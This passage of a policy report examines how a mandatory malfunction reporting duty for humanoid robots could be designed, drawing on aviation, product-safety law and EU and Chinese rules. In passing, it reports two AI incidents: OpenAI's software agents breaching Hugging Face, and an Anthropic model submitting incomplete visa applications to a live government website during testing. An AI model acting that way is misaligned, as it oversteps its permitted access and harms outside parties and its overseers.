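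The maker's simplest solution is to keep data from European robots in Europe, because Article 36 covers only data stored in China. This would not help if the cause of the malfunction was in the training data or source code, which would probably still be in Shenzhen.

### Settlements and missing insurance data

Many injuries lead to a private settlement whose terms neither side may disclose. The Xiangyang family settled on undisclosed terms within days of the first news story. If they had settled a month earlier, the public might never have learned about the kick.

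Section 37 of the American product-safety law requires manufacturers to report a model after three serious lawsuits, which is meant to bring some settlements to the commission's attention. But the commission must keep these reports secret too. The U.S. Code also protects them from subpoenas, so the family of a fourth victim could not subpoena the reports to learn about the first three. Congressional committees can ask to see them.

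In 2016 the commission issued a nonbinding recommendation that settlements and court secrecy orders expressly allow people to report hazards to it. A lawyer who follows this recommendation can settle a robot case confidentially and still send the commission the engineering evidence, although section 6(b) may prevent the public from seeing that evidence.

Private settlements also deprive insurers of data. Chinese insurers already sell cover for injuries that robots cause to third parties, but an insurance employee told 胡淑娟 that her company mostly negotiates the terms of each policy because there are no clear standards. The company works mainly with leading makers. Rental companies are keener to buy, though still in small numbers. The lawyer Luo Sikai said pricing is difficult because there is almost no history of claims, new models differ so much from old ones that past claims may be a poor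 guide, and makers may be unwilling to share their data with insurers.

Four injuries at Chinese robot shows have become public, too few for an insurer to estimate the injury rate precisely. If injuries happen independently, a count of four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 injuries per period of that length. Even an insurer that knew exactly how many hours the robots had worked could be wrong about the rate by a factor of several. To estimate it to within about 10%, the insurer would need nearly 400 claims.

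Insurers could pool their claims, as they do for other risks. They would also need makers to supply hours of use and software versions.

### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

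The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme for near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
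2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.
3. NASA removes details that could identify the people and companies involved, and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name.
4. It puts reports in a public database and publishes lessons from them in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets other conditions. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

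NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Denmark provides better evidence that confidentiality makes people more willing to report. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

It is much harder to show that these reports prevented crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems have all improved too. NASA cautions that its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because they are voluntary. Some people report mainly to protect their licences, and NASA does not verify every account.

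A similar system could work well for humanoid operators. A rental attendant who sees a robot's foot pass a few centimetres from a child's face currently has little reason to tell anyone outside the company. Even under such a system, the attendant would have less incentive to report than a pilot does, because most robot operators have no licence to protect. They may worry more about their employer, so hiding their identity would matter more than waiving a fine.

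Robot makers have less reason than airlines to share reports with their rivals. Airlines fly the same few models of aircraft, so they can learn directly from each other's near misses. American airlines pool flight data through an FAA programme that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, helps to run. Humanoid makers build their own robots and treat their walking software as a competitive advantage. They have more to gain from sharing reports about parts that several of them buy, such as a battery or a common software module.

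Removing identities also takes more useful information out of a report when the fault belongs to one company. "The robot fell when an attendant pressed stop in mid-stride" is a useful warning without any names, but customers can use "Version 42 of the vision model misses glass tables" only if they know whose model it is. Aviation deals with this by handling accidents separately. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and publishes reports that name the airline and the aircraft.

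## How could a reporting duty for humanoids be designed?

Most elements of a reporting duty for humanoids already exist in the rules for cars, medical devices and consumer products. A legislator has to decide which to combine, and each choice has drawbacks.

### The main choices

It seems better for a reporting duty to define the robots it covers by what they can do. The definition of "humanoid" is disputed, and a duty covering every robot would include vacuum cleaners and fenced factory arms. The duty could instead cover, for example, any robot that travels around, has a powered arm or legs and weighs more than 15 kg, whether software or a person controls it. Any weight limit is arbitrary, though, since a 14 kg robot could also knock over a toddler.

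Both the business operating a humanoid and its maker could have a role in reporting, because the maker usually has the logs but the operator is more likely to know about an injury. Han Kun's *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to robot data, advises companies to establish who can update or stop a robot remotely and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions. These may be different firms. The operator could therefore send a short notice of a serious injury to both the authority and the maker, and the maker could add the technical data. This would create some duplicate reports, which the authority could match by serial number. Householders could report voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes mandatory reporting by businesses and voluntary reporting by users and the public as typical in other industries.

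A reporting duty limited to injuries would leave out near misses, and one limited to defects would depend on the maker's judgement. A duty based on observable events, such as a robot not stopping when told to, would leave less room for argument. A badly chosen threshold can exclude even a well-known event. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how OpenAI's software agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, yet California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

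A malfunction report filed within 24 hours will contain mistakes, but it gives the authority a chance to have the log preserved. Waiting 30 days will make the report more accurate, but thousands of robots may have run the same faulty update by then. The maker could send a short notice first and a full report later, though it would have to file twice.

Malfunction reports could go to one office or to several. Separate agencies for homes, workplaces and hospitals have useful expertise, but each would see only some of the robots' falls. Perlo and colleagues note that it is unclear which American body would oversee robots other than vehicles. A new robot agency would need a budget and a statute. A single website that passed each report to the right agencies, like the EU's site for cybersecurity reports, would be cheaper than a new agency, but the agencies would need legal permission to share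 confidential material.

Every month, the authority could publish the robot model, software version, type of event and setting, while withholding names, addresses, video and source code. This would make some incorrect initial reports public and show rivals which updates had failed. The authority should also publish what it did with the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes official records of specific incidents among its criteria for grading AI incident systems, so a law with no visible results does not receive the top score.

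### A tiered scheme

The scheme below combines these choices. Its deadlines and thresholds are illustrative.

| Report | What triggers it | Who files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A death, hospital admission, broken bone or wound that needs stitches | Business operator and maker | Notice within 24 hours of learning of it; maker's full report within 15 days |
| Monthly list | Uncommanded motion, a failed stop, or a fall within 2 m of a person | Maker | 15th of the following month |
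| Quarterly totals | Having robots in use | Maker | 30 days after the quarter ends |

The three malfunctions in the monthly list need careful definitions. "Uncommanded" has to describe a movement that neither the user's instruction nor the scheduled task called for, and that was fast or strong enough to hurt someone. If it meant that the motors moved without a command, it would exclude a kick produced by the robot's neural network, because the network commands the motors.

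A stop should count as failed if it takes longer than the manual specifies or makes the robot fall. For example, a stop would count as failed if a phone app held the command until the end of a dance.

The 2 m limit for falls is based on the robots' size. The average model is 163 cm tall, so its head could land about 163 cm from its feet, and an outstretched arm could reach further. The robot's cameras may have missed a person, so the maker should assume that someone was nearby unless the robot was in a closed area. Falls in research laboratories would count only in the quarterly totals, unless they hurt someone.

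Each one-line entry in the monthly list would give the robot's serial number, the software version, who or what was in control, the setting and the outcome. The quarterly totals would give hours of operation, hours of walking, hours near people and all falls, broken down by model and software version.

Under this scheme, the kick in Xiangyang would have required a notice within a day, because the girl needed stitches. The robot that bruised a bystander after an overnight update would appear in the monthly list wherever it was working. Existing duties to report dangerous products would still apply, so a maker that discovered a bad update on the 3rd of the month could not wait for the monthly list to report it.

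### How many reports would 100,000 robots produce?

A fleet of 100,000 humanoids is roughly one year's Chinese production. In January 2026, forecasts for that year ranged from 62,500 shipments to output of 200,000 robots (任, 郑 and 周, 2026, *2026人形机器人产业展望*). If each robot works 1,000 hours a year, or about four hours every working day, the fleet works 100 million hours a year. The event rates here are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Each event counts only once.

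| Event | Rate per million hours | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.01 | 1 |
| Serious injury | 1 | 100 |
| Uncommanded motion | 20 | 2,000 |
| Failed stop | 10 | 1,000 |
| Fall within 2 m of a person | 100 | 10,000 |
| Any other fall | 900 | 90,000 |

Each year, the authority would receive reports of 101 deaths and serious injuries, and monthly lists with 13,000 lines in total. If 150 makers had robots in use, they would file at most 1,800 monthly lists and 600 sets of quarterly totals a year.

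The threshold for falls matters far more than any other choice. The next table assumes that an official spends 30 minutes on each entry.

| Events that need their own entry | Entries per year | Official's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries only | 101 | 50 |
| Also uncommanded motion and failed stops | 3,101 | 1,550 |
| Also falls within 1 m of a person | About 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Also falls within 2 m of a person | 13,101 | 6,550 |
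| Also every other fall | 103,101 | 51,550 |

The figure for 1 m assumes that people are spread evenly over the floor. The area within 1 m of a robot is a quarter of the area within 2 m, so about a quarter as many falls would happen within 1 m of someone as within 2 m. If each official works 1,700 hours a year, the 2 m rule would need about four officials, and a rule covering every fall would need about 30.

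These results depend entirely on the invented rates. If robots fell near people ten times as often, the 2 m rule would also produce about 103,000 entries. A legislator could let the authority adjust the distance after the first year, when the quarterly totals would show the true number of falls.

### Powers that already exist

Section 27(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act is the closest US equivalent to the order that requires crash reports from carmakers. It lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission order any person to submit written reports for a specific regulatory or enforcement purpose. The order must explain why the commission needs the information and impose the least practicable burden. A single demand for a year's data on falls would easily fit this wording, but companies might challenge a permanent monthly duty in court. Section 16(b) lets the commission require reports from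 manufacturers by rule, which would be legally safer but slower.

Both powers apply only to consumer products, so they would not cover a model sold only to warehouses. The commission's confidentiality rules would also keep most of the reports from the public. The White House budget office must clear any set of questions that goes to ten or more companies, and under federal rules an agency is presumed to reach that number when it questions most of an industry. OSHA could amend its own regulation to make employers name the robot's maker and model when they report a severe injury, but it would still not hear about near misses.

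The European Union's Digital Omnibus already requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's rules on serious incidents and on monitoring after sale into machinery law. The Commission must do this by a delegated act, a Commission measure that amends parts of an existing law. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Parliament or the Council then has two months to object, and either can extend this period by two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline of 2 August 2028, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt the act at any time.

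The delegated act could require the immediate reports, because the AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents. It is a weaker basis for the monthly lists, since a near miss is not a serious incident. The power also covers only high-risk AI, which may leave out some humanoids. The rules on monitoring after sale require companies to collect performance data, so the Commission could perhaps use them to ask for operating hours. But a common format is less likely now that the Omnibus has removed the Commission's power to impose a template for AI monitoring plans by implementing act. The Omnibus instead calls for the Commission to publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

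China could add an accident record to its platform for robot identity codes. This may require little technical work, since the platform already tracks maintenance, joint wear, battery condition and software training history, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology could add a reporting duty to its rules for the codes, which are still a draft.

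The legal step is harder because, under China's Legislation Law, a ministry's rules can't add to companies' obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. Fines that a ministry creates by itself are also generally limited to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm people's life or health. Rules issued jointly with the market regulator, which runs the recall system, would have a firmer legal basis.

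China could also use a mandatory national standard to require an event recorder in every robot. The ministry used this route on 2 December 2026 for a draft ethics standard that would require a one-click switch to turn off a humanoid's emotional mode, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026). Such a standard describes the product, so the duty to submit the recording would probably have to come from another rule.

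Cities can also legislate. Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, became the first Chinese city with its own law on embodied AI robots on 1 May 2026, according to *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). The city's consultation draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, required companies to report leaks of personal data but not injuries. It also allowed an "observation period" in which officials would prefer advice and warnings to penalties.

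### Who has proposed what

There seems to be no published proposal that sets triggers and deadlines for reporting humanoid malfunctions, but researchers, officials and industry bodies have proposed parts of a reporting system.

Perlo and colleagues want standards to require a "black box" that records a robot's sensor input, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that the box would give hackers another way to steal private data. They also want national bodies to certify robots before sale. Li and colleagues call for standardised incident reporting, logging and analysis after accidents. Ezell and colleagues, who write about software agents, want governments to build secure reporting systems, make companies keep and share the key data, and train their own investigators.

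Agarwal, who works for India's telecommunications department, and Nene find in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI incident reporting in most jurisdictions lacks legal mandates, common categories and systematic procedures. Their framework starts with laws and proceeds to standards, assessment procedures, tools and certification. This order makes sense for a mature system, but legislators who waited for agreed standards before requiring any reports would lack the information those reports could provide in the meantime.

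Chinese officials have concentrated on traceability. In an interview by 杨 (2026), Yin Chengxin, who works for the ministry's humanoid standards committee, describes a planned set of safety standards that would cover the robots from development to retirement and make responsibility traceable. An editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, *加强全生命周期管理，是人形机器人健康发展之基* (2026), goes further, arguing that the current standards rank too low and should become national law.

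American officials are designing a process for reporting incidents involving AI models. After Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website during testing, a White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A process for breaches and hacks would be poorly suited to a robot's fall, but the government could use the same channel to receive reports about robots.

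Industry bodies have mostly offered technical standards and voluntary promises. Shanghai's AI industry association has drafted *人形机器人状态监控信息分类与编码* (2025), a coding system for humanoid status data that the makers AgiBot, Fourier and Leju helped to write. It sorts messages by robot part, information source and urgency. The association has also drafted a test for the average time between failures, *人形机器人平均无故障工作时间测试与评定* (2025). According to Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal*, a Chinese robot industry group asks companies to respect ethics, protect privacy and follow the rules. That request is too general to result in any malfunction reports.

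### Objections

Small makers may complain that they can't afford the paperwork. In 2025 Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, while Fourier shipped about 300 and several others only a few, according to 中国电子报 (2026). At the invented rates, 300 robots would produce about 39 entries a year. If each took two hours, the American estimate for a car crash report, they would take one person about two weeks. The fixed cost of developing an event recorder would be a greater burden on a small company. An authority could supply free reporting software and accept yearly totals from small makers, but it should not exempt them from reporting injuries, because their robots may have had the least testing.

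Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats filtering and scalable analysis of reports as essential parts of any reporting system. The monthly lists make filtering easier because software can sort 13,000 uniform lines by model and version before an official reads any of them. Free-text complaints from the public would need a separate queue.

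Companies also fear that victims' lawyers will use their reports against them. A law can provide that a report is not an admission of fault, as American consumer-product law does. It could also keep the authority's conclusions out of court, as American law does with National Transportation Safety Board accident reports. The protection shouldn't extend to the robot's log. Victims need the log to prove what happened, and if the protection covered it, companies would have a reason to attach it to a report to keep it out of court.

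The suspicion of hidden protectionism has some basis, since the United States has restricted new foreign-made humanoids on security grounds. Chinese makers accounted for about 85% of worldwide shipments in 2025, so even if all robots were equally safe, about 85% of the reports would concern Chinese ones. A politician could present that as evidence that Chinese robots are dangerous. Regulators can best address this suspicion by applying the same reporting triggers to domestic and foreign makers and by publishing the number of reports per hour of use alongside the totals. A government could still enforce the duty more strictly against foreign makers, but outsiders could check the published figures for signs of this.

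### Sharing reports across borders

China's exports of all kinds of robots grew by 52% in 2025 to $1.74 billion, according to a commerce ministry guide, *出口商品技术指南* (2026). A fault that first appears in a robot in Munich may therefore also threaten people in Shenzhen or Chicago.

Countries would first have to count the same things. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares definitions of an AI incident. The OECD's definition requires actual harm or a breach of rights, while the AI Incident Database's includes an alleged "near harm". A robot that narrowly missed a child would count only under the database's definition. Countries could avoid much of this problem by using the same six fields in every report: the robot's identity code, software version, type of event, worst injury, who or what was in control, and hours in use. Each country could keep its own legal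 definitions and still exchange this information.

The OECD's GlobalRecalls portal, launched in 2012, collects recall notices from national authorities on one searchable website. It could spread news of a robot recall quickly, but only after a country had decided on the recall and submitted a notice. It does not share the accident reports that might lead to a recall.

The EU has a more direct arrangement with China. Under a 2006 memorandum, it regularly sends China selected data about dangerous Chinese products found in Europe and listed on Safety Gate. According to the European Commission's *Bilateral cooperation*, China's customs administration investigates these alerts and can restrict further exports. The two sides have since renewed the memorandum as an administrative arrangement, and in 2023 they added an action plan for products sold online.

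The results of cooperation are hard to judge, and EUbusiness once described them as "mixed". Products from China accounted for half the alerts in 2022 and 43% (2,006 of 4,671) in 2025, according to Euronews (2026). But the total more than doubled over those years (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026), so the number of alerts about Chinese products rose by more than 70%. More inspections and more online orders would also produce more alerts, so the rise doesn't prove that the exchange failed. National effort also varies widely, with Italy sending 1,193 alerts in 2025 and Greece none.

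The exchange still operates, and both sides say they want more from it. In November 2025 the EU's consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, and the head of China's market regulator agreed to strengthen cooperation on product safety and recalls (MLex, *China, EU pledge closer cooperation on product safety, platform economy*, 2025). On the same trip McGrath complained that many Chinese products fall below EU safety standards but acknowledged that the Commission does not know what proportion do (The Irish Times, *McGrath calls for greater co-operation from China on product safety*, 2025). European lawmakers raised dangerous products with the regulator again on a later visit to Beijing (Daily Mirror, *EU lawmakers press China on unsafe products on rare Beijing visit*).

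The arrangement has two weaknesses for humanoids. It carries only alerts, not the accident notices that manufacturers file. The alerts also go to customs, which can stop exports, while the market regulator handles recalls inside China. Customs would have to pass the alerts to that regulator before they could protect Chinese users.

The EU's exchange with Canada is a better model for accident reports, because it is automated and includes information that neither side publishes. The EU has had only an informal dialogue with the United States on consumer products since 2022. An exchange with China could begin with the six common fields, which contain no video, personal details or source code, but Chinese authorities might still have to approve the transfer of data stored in China.
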